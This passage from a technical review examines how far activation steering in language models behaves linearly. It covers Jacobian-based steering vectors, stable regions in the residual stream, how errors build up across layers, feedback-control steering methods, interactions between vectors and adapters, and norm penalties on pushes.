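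For one behaviour on Llama, the paper also tests a loss that replaces the single target token with a contrast between 6–8 tokens expressing the behaviour and 6–8 expressing its opposite. The sharp directions from the two losses overlapped with a cosine of 0.61, where 1 would mean that they span the same space. This suggests that the sharp directions don't depend entirely on one token. The test doesn't separate the two sources of curvature, because the new loss also has different softmax curvature.

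A sweep of the logits would provide a second check. It should compare two directions at strengths that give the same predicted change in the logits, rather than at equal push lengths. If the sharp direction still has a larger relative linearity error, the network really is more nonlinear along it.

### Vectors chosen for a large linear response

If sharp directions mostly have large first-order effects, they might also make good steering vectors. In *Behavior Steering via Layer-to-Layer Jacobian Singular Vectors*, Ayyub and Strand look for directions with the largest linear response. Their method, power steering, takes the Jacobian J from one layer to a later one and finds its top right singular vector, the unit vector v for which Jv is longest. It uses power iteration, which avoids building J. Power iteration starts from a random vector v, repeatedly replaces v with JᵀJv, and rescales the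 result to length 1. Finding several such vectors takes roughly 15 forward passes per pair of layers.

*An Exploration of the J Lens* applies the same decomposition to the Jacobian J from a layer to the logits. The right singular vectors of J are the eigenvectors of JᵀJ, which is the Gauss–Newton term without the softmax weights F.

An alternative is to optimise the response of the real, nonlinear model. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* introduced MELBO, which fixes the length of the push and searches for the vector that most changes a later layer. The paper reports that, in one test on a small Qwen model, a vector trained on a single arithmetic problem made the model reason step by step and raised its accuracy on other problems of the same kind from 11% to 63%.

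MELBO and power steering should find the same direction when the push is short and may find different ones when it is long. For example, if a push with components x and y changes a later layer by x + 5y², the Jacobian at zero points along x, so power steering returns x. For pushes of length up to 0.1, x also gives the largest nonlinear response. At length 1, a push almost entirely along y gives a response of 5.05, while a push along x gives 1. Power steering misses y because it uses the Jacobian at the starting point, where the slope along y is zero.

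Ayyub and Strand compared the methods on Qwen3-14B with seven sets of questions about behaviours relevant to AI risk. Power steering closely matched MELBO on logit differences, while MELBO did modestly better on generated text. Both outperformed contrastive activation addition. For these tasks, the Jacobian usually identified directions about as useful as those from nonlinear optimisation. But these results don't show that the response stays proportional to the steering strength. For example, the slope of a tanh curve at zero gives the correct sign of the response at any strength, even though the curve flattens out.

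*Deep Causal Transcoding* compares three approximations of how a change in activations at one layer affects activations at least ten or so layers later. The linear one uses the singular vectors of the Jacobian, the quadratic one uses the second derivatives, and the exponential one includes information from every order. The linear approximation gave the least promising results, and the exponential one gave the best.

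Besides neglected curvature, another possible reason is that singular vectors are always perpendicular to each other, while the directions a model uses for different behaviours may not be. An approximation to the linear method that takes less compute, based on a random projection of the Jacobian, often found more useful directions than the exact method. Higher-order terms can't explain this, because both methods use only first derivatives.

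Power steering uses directions with large first-order effects, whereas the sharp removal of Azizi and colleagues discards directions that probably have large first-order effects too. The directions needn't be the same, since power steering measures changes in a later hidden state and sharp removal measures changes in a loss. A strong direction can also be useful when we choose it for its effect on a behaviour, but harmful when it is an accidental part of a vector meant to do something else. Applying both decompositions to the same layer and prompts would show how much the directions overlap.

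### Flat regions with steep edges

The linear range can be short even when the second derivative at the starting point is small, because the response can change abruptly further away. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) found this pattern in OLMo and Qwen2 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. They took the last token's hidden state after the first layer for two prompts and moved in a straight line from one to the other. At 50 points along the line, they ran the remaining layers and measured how far the final hidden state had moved.

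For dissimilar prompts, such as two ending in "the street was very" and "the street was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues call the flat parts stable regions. Three pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", gave nearly straight curves in the smallest Qwen2 model. The difference between similar and dissimilar pairs was smaller in larger Qwen2 models.

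On 1,000 pairs of unrelated prompts, the jumps were steeper in larger models and in models trained for longer, while untrained models had nearly straight curves. Results were similar in several other model families, although Gemma was an exception. In one Qwen2 model, starting after the seventh layer instead of the first made the curve smoother, but a clear jump remained.

Derivatives taken where the output is nearly flat are poor predictors of the jump, as with the attention weight that started at 0.001. The relative linearity error can also become very large while the output has barely changed. For a starting point in a stable region, it therefore helps to report both the usual linear range and the strength at which the absolute error becomes important.

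The nearly straight curves for similar prompts are weaker evidence of linearity than they look, because they show only how far the output has moved. If the output turns steadily through 60° at constant length, its distance from the starting point grows almost in a straight line, reaching 52% of its final value halfway through the turn. But by the end, a first-order prediction of the output vector has a relative error of 51%, because it misses the change of direction. To test linearity, we need to compare the vectors, not just the distances.

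A follow-up, *Activation Plateaus* (2025), examines what causes the jumps in GPT-2 Large. The plateaus gradually became flatter and their boundaries steeper as more layers separated the altered hidden state from the readout. Fixing every MLP's output at its average along the path removed the plateaus, while doing the same to attention had little effect. The curves were almost the same in a version of the model without LayerNorm. *Activation Plateaus* reports that the size of the MLP Jacobians rises sharply at the boundary, so the slope changes over a short distance.

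These results suggest that the MLPs are the main source of the jumps in that model. Normalisation may still contribute in ordinary models, because the version without LayerNorm was fine-tuned from one that had it, and its MLPs may have taken over LayerNorm's function. The experiments also moved along an arc between the hidden states of two prompts, so they don't directly test adding a steering vector.

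Gates alone don't explain where the boundaries lie. Janiak and colleagues found that a path between two prompts typically crosses one boundary, even though hundreds or thousands of MLP gates change sign along it. In *Activation Plateaus*, more neurons changed sign per unit of distance near the boundary than elsewhere, so the jump there may come from many neurons changing together.

Whether a steering vector moves activations out of a stable region depends partly on its direction. A vector built from two contrasting sets of prompts may point towards another stable region, while a random vector of the same length may leave the activations inside the first. *Mechanistically Eliciting Latent Behaviors in Language Models* reports that random vectors as long as its learned ones usually either left the text unchanged or produced only uninteresting rephrasings. Measuring the linear range with random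 vectors could therefore greatly overestimate it for a vector chosen to change behaviour.

### Is it curvature, or a different slope on each prompt?

A steering vector can have the opposite of its intended effect because the response curves back, or because its slope has the wrong sign on that prompt from the start. Azizi and colleagues attribute such reversals to sharp directions. A test at one steering strength can't distinguish these causes, as three imaginary prompts show:

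| Prompt | Response | α = 0.1 | α = 1 | α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | α | 0.100 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| B | −0.5α | −0.050 | −0.5 | −1.5 |
| C | α − 0.5α² | 0.095 | 0.5 | −1.5 |

At a strength of 3, steering fails equally badly on prompts B and C. The response on B is exactly linear, but the vector points the wrong way there. On C, the vector works at low strengths, but its effect reverses beyond a strength of 2. Lowering the strength can fix C, but B needs a different vector.

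Azizi and colleagues average their reversal rates over ten strengths from 0.25 to 5, which mixes the two kinds of failure. The Gauss–Newton term can't separate them either, because it squares the changes in the logits. If two tokens are equally likely on every prompt, a direction that always raises the gap between their logits by 20 has the same Gauss–Newton curvature as one that raises it by 20 on half the prompts and lowers it by 20 on the rest. Only the second direction is unreliable, and we need the slope on each prompt to identify it.

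Braun studied why steering is more reliable for some behaviours than others, using contrastive activation addition on Llama 2-7B-Chat and 36 sets of two-choice questions. Each training pair gives a difference between hidden states, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. Steering was more reliable when the individual differences pointed in nearly the same direction as the average, and when examples with and without the behaviour were well separated along the steering vector.

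Seven formats for the training prompts gave vectors that pointed in noticeably different directions but performed similarly overall and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction is a poor approximation of how the model represents a behaviour.

This conclusion doesn't require the response to curve as α increases. Both of Braun's predictors come from the hidden states of the training examples, so we can use them to identify a vector that is likely to be unreliable before we steer with it. But we can't use them to determine whether a particular failure resembles B or C. To find out, we could calculate the slope on each prompt and then sweep the steering strength. A slope with the wrong sign indicates that the direction was badly chosen for that prompt, while a slope with the correct sign followed by a reversal indicates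 curvature.

*Steering Vector Fields for Context-Aware Inference-Time* (2026) addresses the case where the best direction varies with the hidden state. Its method learns a function that scores how strongly a hidden state expresses a concept, then steers along the gradient of that score at the current hidden state. The paper reports stronger and more reliable control than with a fixed vector. Choosing a new direction for each prompt could correct a failure like B. It wouldn't by itself prevent a failure like C, because a direction that works at the starting point can stop working as steering moves the hidden state farther away.

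## Do linear predictions hold across many layers and for several vectors at once?

If we add a steering vector at layer 10 of a 30-layer model, about 20 more blocks process the result before the logits. The slope of the first-order prediction is exact for any number of blocks, because the chain rule gives the true derivative as the product of the blocks' Jacobians. But the prediction's error can grow with the number of blocks, because each block can add curvature.

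### How errors build up with depth

Let f₁ be the first block after steering is applied, f₂ the next block, and J₁ and J₂ their Jacobians in the unsteered run. Let D²f[v, w] be the rate at which the slope of f along v changes as the hidden state moves along w. For a scalar readout with Hessian H, it equals vᵀHw.

The first block turns the push αv into

αJ₁v + ½α²D²f₁[v, v] + higher-order terms.

The second block multiplies this change by J₂ and adds half of its own second derivative along it. Up to second order, the result is

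αJ₂J₁v + ½α²(D²f₂[J₁v, J₁v] + J₂D²f₁[v, v]).

The term J₂D²f₁[v, v] is the first block's curvature along v, multiplied by the second block's slope. The term D²f₂[J₁v, J₁v] is the second block's curvature along J₁v, the push that reaches it. If the first block triples the length of the push without changing its direction, the first-order effect triples but the second term becomes nine times as large, so its contribution to the relative linearity error triples.

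The same pattern holds for a longer stack of blocks. Each block contributes its second derivative along the perturbation that reaches it, and the Jacobians of the later blocks map that contribution to the readout.

A one-dimensional example shows how much the amplification matters. Suppose every block turns a change x into gx + ½cx², where g is the block's gain and c its curvature. After n blocks, the second-order term divided by the first-order term is

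(cα/2g)(1 + g + g² + … + gⁿ⁻¹).

The table uses c = 0.01 and α = 1.

| Number of blocks | Gain 0.9 | Gain 1.0 | Gain 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 3.6% | 5.0% | 7.2% |
| 20 | 4.9% | 10.0% | 26.0% |
| 40 | 5.5% | 20.0% | 201% |

With a gain of 0.9, the error levels off because the push shrinks before the later blocks can curve it. With a gain of 1.1, the error eventually grows exponentially, and by the last entry the expansion is no longer useful. The example is pessimistic in one respect, because all the blocks curve in the same direction. If the signs of the curvature were random, the error at a gain of 1 would grow roughly with the square root of the depth and reach only about 3% after 40 blocks.

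In a transformer, the skip connection carries the push forward, which moves the gain closer to 1. Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez show an example from a GPT-2-style model in which the Jacobian between one token's hidden states at adjacent layers has a dominant diagonal, so each coordinate mostly passes to the same coordinate in the next layer.

Normalisation also affects how the gain translates into error, because each block's curvature depends on the length of the push relative to that of the hidden state. If the hidden state doubles in length while the push stays the same length, the push is half its original relative size when it reaches later blocks. Errors grow quickly with depth when the blocks amplify the push faster than the hidden state grows.

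### A composition test in GPT-2

Olivieri and Pérez Rodríguez tested whether one can predict a push's effect in two stages, first from the steered layer to an intermediate layer, then from there to later layers. They added a unit-length direction, multiplied by a strength, to one token's hidden state. They recorded the resulting change at the intermediate layer for every token, since attention spreads a push to later tokens. In a second run, they added that change to the unsteered hidden states at the intermediate layer and ran the remaining layers. The composition error is the difference between the two runs' effects on all later layers, divided by the size of the first run's effect.

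The error was smallest at intermediate steering strengths. It rose at large strengths, which the researchers interpret as the breakdown of linear transport, and at very small ones, where the response was too weak to measure reliably.

This test is informative about linearity only if the second run received the first-order response rather than the exact measured change. The later hidden states depend only on the hidden states at the intermediate layer, so adding the exact change for every token would make the two runs match at any strength, however nonlinear the model is. The written procedure extracts the measured change but also describes it as the first-order response, so it is unclear which one the second run received.

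Even then, the comparison would test only part of the remainder. Let f₁ now stand for all the layers before the hand-off and f₂ for all those after it. The direct run applies f₂ to f₁(h + αv), and the second run applies it to f₁(h) + αJ₁v. To second order, the results differ by ½α²J₂D²f₁[v, v]. The curvature term from the later layers, D²f₂[J₁v, J₁v], cancels because both runs pass nearly the same perturbation through the real later layers. To test the whole chain, one would compare the direct effect with the fully linear prediction, αJ₂J₁v.

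Their accurate predictions for capital-city pushes don't show whether linear predictions hold across many layers either, because only one block followed the push. When they added such pushes at other layers of GPT-2 small and medium, those in early layers had little effect on the answer and those near the end had a large one, probably because information about the country reaches the last token only gradually.

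### Do different prompts share a layer's Jacobian?

Predicting one layer at a time and correcting the prediction along the way can limit the effect of depth. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026) do this in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, using Jacobians that they compute once and reuse for every prompt. Their method therefore relies on different prompts having similar Jacobians at the same layer.

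To test this, the researchers computed Jacobians for the last token's hidden state at 50 inputs per layer. Each Jacobian had a few singular values much larger than the rest, so a few directions dominated its output. They compared these output directions for every pair of inputs, using a score from 0 to 1 that gives more weight to directions with larger singular values.

In Gemma-2-2B, the scores for unrelated prompts reached about 0.8 in early and late layers and were lower in the middle. When the prompts were all about one concept, clouds, the scores were more consistent, at around 0.5 in the middle layers. Qwen-2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-1B and Llama-3-8B showed similar patterns. The scores were lower when one prompt was code and the other was Japanese text or an attempted jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training), but some similarity remained.

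A high score is limited evidence of a shared Jacobian, because the formula uses the output directions and singular values but not the input directions. Suppose one Jacobian turns a push along x into a change along z, and another turns a push along y into the same change. They get a perfect score of 1, although a push along x has no effect under the second. A Jacobian and its negative also score 1, so a steering vector's effect could reverse between prompts without lowering the score. Comparing Jv across prompts, for the intended steering vector v, would avoid both problems.

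The experiment also doesn't test proportionality on a single prompt, because the researchers didn't measure the linearity error over a range of push sizes.

### Correcting predictions with feedback

Skifstad and colleagues' steering method, A-LQR, first finds a direction v at each layer by subtracting the average hidden state for examples without a concept from the average for examples with it. The inner product of v (scaled to unit length) with a hidden state measures how strongly that state expresses the concept. The user chooses a number λ, and the target at each layer is λ times the distance between the two averages.

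The method then approximates every layer by its Jacobian at the average hidden state of the examples with the concept. The linear quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard method in control theory, uses these Jacobians to find pushes that minimise a weighted sum of squared deviations from the target and squared push lengths. It works backwards from the last layer, so each push takes into account how the later layers should carry it forward. The result is a matrix K for each layer, and the push is

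Δh = (target − v·h)Kv.

The matrices stay fixed, but the method measures v·h during each run. If the linear model overestimated the effect at an earlier layer, the gap between v·h and the target remains larger than expected, so the next push is larger.

For example, suppose the linear model predicts that each push will close the whole gap, but each push closes only 80% of it. A gap of 10 then shrinks to 2, 0.4 and 0.08 over three layers. Without feedback, the first error of 2 would remain. Feedback can also widen the gap. If each push has 2.5 times its predicted effect, a gap of 10 becomes −15 and then 22.5. The gap also grows if each push has the opposite of its predicted effect. In this simple case, feedback shrinks the gap if the true effect has the predicted sign and is less than twice the predicted size, so the linear model can be quite inaccurate and still be useful.

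Skifstad and colleagues also bound how errors build up over layers. They measure the deviation of the hidden state from a reference run, made up of the average hidden states of the examples with the concept. If A is a layer's Jacobian, then

next deviation = (A − K) × current deviation + remainder − mismatch.

The mismatch arises because the average hidden states aren't an exact run of the model. The remainder is at most ½L times the squared deviation, where L is a constant for the layer that plays the same role as the constant in Taylor's bound. The bound on the final error adds up the contributions from all the layers, each multiplied by the A − K matrices of the later layers. If these matrices shrink deviations, errors from early layers fade. In the depth table's terms, feedback can reduce a gain of 1.1 to 0.9.

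The bound applies only when the deviation from the reference run is small. Weak steering doesn't guarantee this, because the deviation also includes ordinary differences between the current prompt and the examples.

To test the bound, the researchers estimated L at each layer as the largest value in a sample of runs, and compared the resulting bound with the errors in ten runs. In Gemma-2-2B, the errors stayed below the bound at every layer. The bound became looser for jailbreak prompts and for Japanese text with a reference run based on code, but the errors remained stable. Because the constants came from observed runs, the test mainly shows that other runs behaved similarly. An error can also fall below a loose bound and still be large relative to the first-order effect.

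#### Does the linear model improve steering?

The most useful comparison is with S-PID, a simpler controller that the researchers built to follow the same targets without using Jacobians. In Llama-3-8B, 5.14% of unsteered continuations were toxic, compared with 0.66% under S-PID and 0.12% under A-LQR. The figures for Gemma-2-2B were 4.16%, 0.80% and 0.18%. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable the text is under another model, rose by similar amounts under both controllers in these two models. In Qwen-2.5-3B, it rose from 9.0 to 22.4 under A-LQR and to 376 under S-PID.

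A separate test on highly toxic prompts compared the two controllers at several values of λ. At the same λ, S-PID usually reduced toxicity more, but its text often became repetitive at high λ. Since the same λ has different effects under the two controllers, comparing settings with similar toxicity is fairer. On Llama-3-8B, S-PID reached 0.7% toxicity with 27% of word pairs distinct, while A-LQR reached 1.3% with 55%. At similar toxicity, A-LQR also did better on three other models, but S-PID's text was more varied on Gemma-2-9B.

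These results suggest that a rough linear model can help choose less disruptive pushes, especially when steering is strong. But the feedback controls only the hidden state's component along v. Even if the controller reaches its target exactly, the probability of a toxic answer can still vary nonlinearly with that component.

### Treating the remainder as a disturbance

*Activation Steering with a Feedback Controller* uses proportional–integral–derivative (PID) control, which is common in industry and doesn't require a detailed model of the system. The paper takes pairs of prompts with and without a desired behaviour and defines the error e as the average difference between their hidden states at a layer. If u is the push that should close this gap and A is the average Jacobian of the layer, the error at the next layer is

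A(e − u) + w.

Since the equation is exact, the disturbance w contains both the Taylor remainder and the mismatch between prompts' Jacobians.

The paper shows that activation addition and several related methods are forms of proportional control, in which the push is a fixed multiple of the current error. If each layer multiplies the error by at most q, where q is less than 1, a disturbance of size at most W eventually leaves an error of at most W/(1 − q). With q = 0.5 and W = 0.1, this limit is 0.2. A constant disturbance generally leaves some error, because the push shrinks as the error shrinks.

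The integral term adds up the errors from earlier layers, so the push keeps growing until it cancels a steady disturbance. It can cancel only the part of w that a push can produce through A. It can also overshoot the target, and the derivative term reduces the overshoot by responding to how quickly the error changes.

The stability result for proportional and integral control assumes that

- the norm of A is at most some finite number M at every layer;
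- proportional control alone multiplies the error by at most q < 1 at every layer;
- q + Mh is less than 1, where h is the size of the integral gain.

If these conditions hold, the error stays within a limit that depends on its starting value and the size of the disturbance. The paper then proves that adding a derivative term preserves stability if its gain is small enough. If M is 2 and the proportional gain is 0.8, proportional control leaves at most 2 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.4 of the error, so the integral gain must be below 0.3. If M is 5, the same proportional gain no longer guarantees that the error shrinks, because 5 × 0.2 = 1. A single strongly amplified direction can therefore violate the assumptions.

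The Taylor remainder also depends on the error and the push, so it isn't an outside disturbance of fixed size. Suppose the error changes from e to 0.5e + 0.1e² at each layer. An error of 4 shrinks to 3.6 and then to about 3.1. An error of 6 grows to 6.6 and keeps growing, even though the linear part alone would halve it at each layer. The stability result holds if w stays bounded, but we would have to show separately that the pushes are small enough to keep it bounded.

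The result also describes behaviour over many steps, while language models usually have only tens of layers. The paper illustrates its theory with a randomly initialised 150-layer model and with Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. In both, proportional control left a persistent error. Adding the integral term removed that error but caused overshoot, which adding the derivative term reduced.

In practice, PID steering computes its vectors from a training dataset before the model is used. Skifstad and colleagues point out that this makes it effectively open-loop, because it doesn't measure the error on the current prompt. It can correct an average error in advance, but it can't adjust when the remainder on a new prompt is unusually large. A-LQR measures the current hidden state, although its Jacobians are also fixed in advance.

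The reported gains from the integral and derivative terms are modest. On Gemma-2-2B, PID steering reduced toxic continuations from 4.17% to 0.51%, while the corresponding proportional method reduced them to 0.68%. On Llama-3-8B, PID steering reduced them from 5.80% to 0.72%, while the proportional method reduced them to 1.21%. These differences between the two methods are about as large as the variation between repeated runs. In Skifstad and colleagues' tests on Qwen-2.5-14B, PID steering didn't reduce toxicity, which was 3.52% with steering and 3.26% without.

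### Two safe pushes can interact

Adding two steering vectors, v with strength α and w with strength β, gives the second-order term

½D²f[αv + βw, αv + βw] = ½α²D²f[v, v] + ½β²D²f[w, w] + αβD²f[v, w].

The first two parts are the curvature along each vector, which we can measure by steering with one vector at a time. The cross term αβD²f[v, w] appears only when we add both vectors, and a superposition test measures this term to leading order.

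The hidden unit in the earlier gated MLP example had a SiLU gate input of 1 and a value of 2. This time, one steering vector raises only the gate input and another raises only the value.

| Push | Exact change in output | First-order prediction | Relative linearity error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gate input + 0.2 | 0.382 | 0.371 | 3.0% |
| Value + 0.2 | 0.146 | 0.146 | 0% |
| Both | 0.567 | 0.517 | 9.6% |

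The linear prediction's error stays within a 5% tolerance for each push alone, but exceeds it when the pushes are combined. Most of the combined error comes from the cross term, because the higher value also multiplies the increase in the gate.

The two vectors in the example could interact even if they were perpendicular in the hidden state, because the MLP multiplies the gate by the value. For a scalar readout, the cross term vanishes when vᵀHw is zero, and vᵀw being zero doesn't guarantee that.

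Vectors at different layers can interact too. If we add αv before block f₁ and βw after it, the cross term at the output of f₂ is αβD²f₂[J₁v, w]. The first block contributes nothing to the interaction because w is added after it, but every later block can.

The number of possible interactions grows quickly, from 3 pairs among three vectors to 45 pairs among ten. Suppose each of n vectors has strength α and slope a, each has curvature b, and each pair has an interaction c. The second-order term divided by the first-order term is then

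α(b + (n − 1)c)/(2a).

If the interactions between n steering vectors all have the same sign, then as n grows, we eventually have to reduce each vector's strength roughly in proportion to 1/n to keep the same relative accuracy. Interactions with random signs partly cancel, so adding vectors reduces accuracy much less. The relative error can also be high when the vectors' first-order effects cancel, as in attribution patching.

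Skifstad and colleagues steered towards two concepts at once by tracking a separate target for each. They began stories with "Once upon a time" and used another model to judge the completions. As λ rose from 0.5 to 2.5, the share of completions about football rose from 14% to 90%, and the share about church rose from 2% to 62%. Joint steering is therefore possible in this case, but to tell whether the effects add, we would have to compare these rates with those from steering towards each concept alone.

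### Steering vectors from weight changes

Kunda and colleagues use the first-order expansion to construct vectors that should combine well. They start with one LoRA adapter (a low-rank weight change) per behaviour, because researchers have had some success combining behaviours by adding adapters. Merging two adapters ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ with strengths s₁ and s₂ gives the weight change s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂.

The hidden state at a chosen layer now depends on these strengths. Its derivative with respect to s₁, evaluated with all strengths at zero, is the direction in which the hidden state starts to move as we turn on the first adapter. First-order steering uses this derivative as the steering vector for the first behaviour, and the corresponding derivatives for the others. To combine behaviours, it multiplies each vector by its strength and adds the results to the original model's hidden state.

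The approximation error is the distance between this sum and the hidden state of the merged model. The Hessian in the paper's bound includes mixed derivatives with respect to different adapter strengths, so the bound covers interactions between adapters as well as curvature along each one. Because the bound grows with the squared length of the vector of strengths, the bound for three adapters at full strength is three times the bound for one, even if the largest Hessian norms stay the same. Full strength is also a large step, because the approximation then estimates the entire effect of fine-tuning from its initial slope.

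Averaging the Jacobian over inputs adds a second error, whose mean square is at most ½L²Q². L is the largest distance between two inputs in the dataset, and Q is the fastest rate at which the Jacobian changes with the input. Any two Jacobians therefore differ by at most LQ, so the mean squared distance between pairs is at most L²Q². The mean squared distance from the average is half of that.

#### Training the adapters to interact less

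HeRD-Merging (Hessian regularized differentiable merging) adds a correction for each combination of behaviours. For two adapters, the weight change becomes

s₁ΔW₁ + s₂ΔW₂ + ηs₁s₂R,

where R is a trainable low-rank matrix and η is a number between 0 and 1. With three behaviours, there are three corrections for pairs and one for all three together.

Such a term can help when, for example, a coordinate of the hidden state changes by s₁ + s₂ + 2s₁s₂. Adding a correction of −2s₁s₂ makes the response exactly linear without changing its slopes at zero.

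Training has two stages. The first sets every η to 1 and trains the matrices R. To get the target distribution, the method multiplies the change in log-probability that each separate adapter causes by that adapter's strength, adds up the results, and normalises. The second stage fixes the matrices and chooses the values of η. It penalises mismatch with the target distribution, curvature, variation between prompts, and the size of the corrections. The curvature penalty divides the second derivative by the first, since otherwise the method could reduce curvature by weakening the adapters' effects.

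In the basic method, the corrections don't change the steering vectors, because the product s₁s₂ has zero slope when both strengths are zero. Kunda and colleagues therefore use a more general version of the expansion with HeRD-Merging, so an improvement in steering may come from better vectors as well as from a smaller remainder.

#### Results

The experiments used three writing styles: elaborate analogies, bullet points and archaic, sophisticated language. The researchers steered each model at one layer and generated 100 answers for every combination of the styles. A trained classifier judged whether each requested style was present. Adherence to a style is the share of answers in which the classifier found it.

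| Model | First-order steering with HeRD-Merging | First-order steering without it | Best other method for that model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 64.7% | 55.4% | 25.4% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 42.5% | 40.7% | 39.2% |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 32.0% | 31.8% | 31.3% |
| Average | 46.4% | 42.6% | 30.3% |

The last figure is for Linear-AcT, the other method with the highest average over all three models. It steers with a linear map fitted to examples with and without a behaviour.

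Most of the advantage comes from Qwen. HeRD-Merging raised adherence by 9.3 percentage points on Qwen, compared with 1.8 on Mistral and 0.2 on Gemma. Qwen's adherence rose from 56.2% to 77.8% for sophisticated language but didn't improve for analogies. Analogies were also hard to produce in the other models. On Gemma, first-order steering produced them in only 0.5% of answers, with or without HeRD-Merging.

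These rates support using the method to combine styles, at least on Qwen. They are indirect evidence about linearity because they measure behaviour, not the distance between the predicted and true hidden states. One could measure that distance by running the merged model and comparing its hidden state with two predictions, one from the Jacobian for the same prompt and one from the average Jacobian. The error of the first prediction would be the Taylor remainder, and the difference between the two predictions would be the effect of averaging.

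Even a remainder of zero wouldn't make the model's output linear in the strengths. The bound only covers the computation up to the steered layer, and the later layers still respond nonlinearly to the vector added there. Suppose one adapter changes a hidden state by exactly 2s, and the later layers turn that change into tanh(2s). First-order steering then reproduces the merged model at every strength, but at s = 1 the output is 0.96, which is 52% below the linear prediction of 2. The bound therefore helps us judge whether steering imitates the merged weights, but we need a separate test of the later layers to find out whether doubling the strengths doubles the effect.

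Changing the weights worked much better than steering. Models merged with HeRD-Merging had an average adherence of 79.9%, compared with 46.4% for the steering vectors. We can't attribute this gap to the linear approximation alone, because the merged models had adapters in every layer, while steering acted at only one.

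## How does a limit on the size of the push help?

Halving the length of a push halves the bound on its relative linearity error. A training objective can keep pushes short with a norm penalty, a term that grows with the length of the push. A method can also set a maximum length. Either limit can guarantee a nearly linear response, but only if we account for the readout's curvature when choosing it.

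### A penalty on length

Suppose we want to raise a scalar readout whose gradient at the unsteered hidden state is g. To first order, a push Δh raises the readout by gᵀΔh, so a longer push always looks better. With a norm penalty, we instead maximise

gᵀΔh − ½λ‖Δh‖²,

where the number λ sets how heavily length counts. The derivative with respect to Δh is g − λΔh, which is zero at Δh = g/λ. The best push therefore points along the gradient and has length ‖g‖/λ.

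The predicted effect of this push is gᵀΔh = ‖g‖²/λ. If the curvature along the push is at most K, Taylor's bound limits the remainder to ½K‖g‖²/λ². Dividing this limit by the predicted effect gives a relative linearity error of at most K/(2λ). A λ of at least K/(2τ) therefore keeps the error within a tolerance τ.

For example, suppose the gradient has length 3, K is 4, and the tolerance is 10%. Then λ must be at least 4/0.2 = 20. At λ = 20, the push has length 0.15 and a predicted effect of 0.45. The remainder is at most ½ × 4 × 0.15² = 0.045.

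Training usually maximises the model's real response, not its linear approximation, so upward curvature can make the push longer. At the best push, the gradient at the steered hidden state equals λΔh. Since the gradient changes by at most K‖Δh‖ between the original and steered states, the predicted effect gᵀΔh is at least (λ − K)‖Δh‖². The relative error is then at most K/(2(λ − K)) if λ > K. In the example, this raises the limit from 10% to 12.5%, and bringing it back to 10% requires λ = 24. The readout 3x + 2x² reaches the limit exactly. With λ = 3, the penalised objective for this readout would be 3x + 0.5x², which grows without bound, so the penalty wouldn't keep the push finite.

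If we choose a penalty without knowing K, we can't guarantee anything about linearity. With λ = 20, the first formula gives a limit of 10% if K is 4 and 1,000% if K is 400. The right λ also depends on the units of the readout. If we multiply a loss by ten, its curvature is also multiplied by ten, so λ has to be ten times larger.

One steering vector often has to work on many prompts. Maximising the average linear effect gives Δh = ḡ/λ, where ḡ is the average gradient. The limit K/(2λ) on the relative error then applies to the average effect, but not to each prompt. If a prompt's gradient is perpendicular to ḡ, the predicted effect is zero, so any curvature makes the relative error infinite.

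### A cap on length

We could instead maximise gᵀΔh over all pushes no longer than r. The best push has length r and again points along the gradient. In numerical optimisation, the set of allowed steps is called a trust region because one trusts the approximation there.

For a single prompt, a cap of r gives the same push as a penalty with λ = ‖g‖/r, so in the example we could replace λ = 20 with r = 0.15. But the cap and the penalty behave differently across prompts with different gradients. In the table, we keep K at 4 and use the linear objective.

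| Length of gradient | Push with λ = 20 | Limit on relative error | Push with r = 0.15 | Limit on relative error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 10% | 0.15 | 30% |
| 3 | 0.15 | 10% | 0.15 | 10% |
| 9 | 0.45 | 10% | 0.15 | 3.3% |

The penalty shortens the push where the readout responds weakly, which keeps the relative error within 10% on every prompt. It also allows longer pushes on prompts with steep gradients, so K has to hold over a larger region. The cap keeps the remainder below 0.045 on every prompt, so it is more useful when absolute error matters.

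Trust-region algorithms don't need K in advance. After each step, they compare the actual change with the predicted one and shrink the region if the two disagree too much. We can do the same for steering by halving a proposed strength until the measured relative linearity error is within the tolerance. Or we could keep the length fixed and reduce K, which curvature penalties like the one in HeRD-Merging aim to do.

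### Penalising parameters instead of the push

Many learned steering methods calculate the push from the current hidden state, and their training penalties often apply to the parameters of that calculation. Suppose the push is Δh = Ah, where A is a learned matrix. The length of the push is at most the largest singular value of A times the length of h. Keeping that singular value below 0.1 keeps the push below a tenth of the length of h, but a hidden state of length 100 can still move by almost 10.

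If the push is W₂W₁h, multiplying W₁ by ten and dividing W₂ by ten changes a penalty on the two matrices but leaves every push unchanged. The same distinction between the size of the weights and the size of the push applies to fine-tuning. In the expansions by Adila and colleagues, the error for steering is of the order of the squared length of the push, while the error for fine-tuning is of the order of the square of the sum of the norms of the weight changes. Limiting one of these quantities doesn't necessarily limit the other.

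Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *End-to-end Learning of Sparse Interventions on Activations to Steer Generation*, penalise parameters. Their method, LinEAS, replaces each activation vector h at the chosen layers with

T(h) = ω ⊙ h + b,

which rescales and shifts every coordinate separately. With ω = 1 and b = 0 in every coordinate, T is the identity and changes nothing. The method trains the maps at all layers together. It runs prompts from a source set, such as toxic sentences, through the steered model and prompts from a target set through the original one. For each coordinate, it sorts the values from the two sets and adds up the squared differences, so that training makes the two distributions similar at every layer.

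An optional regulariser pulls each map towards the identity by penalising ω − 1 and b. One part sums their absolute values, and another sums the lengths of each layer's parameter vectors. After each training step, the method shrinks these deviations and sets the smallest to exactly zero, so many coordinates, and sometimes whole layers, remain unchanged.

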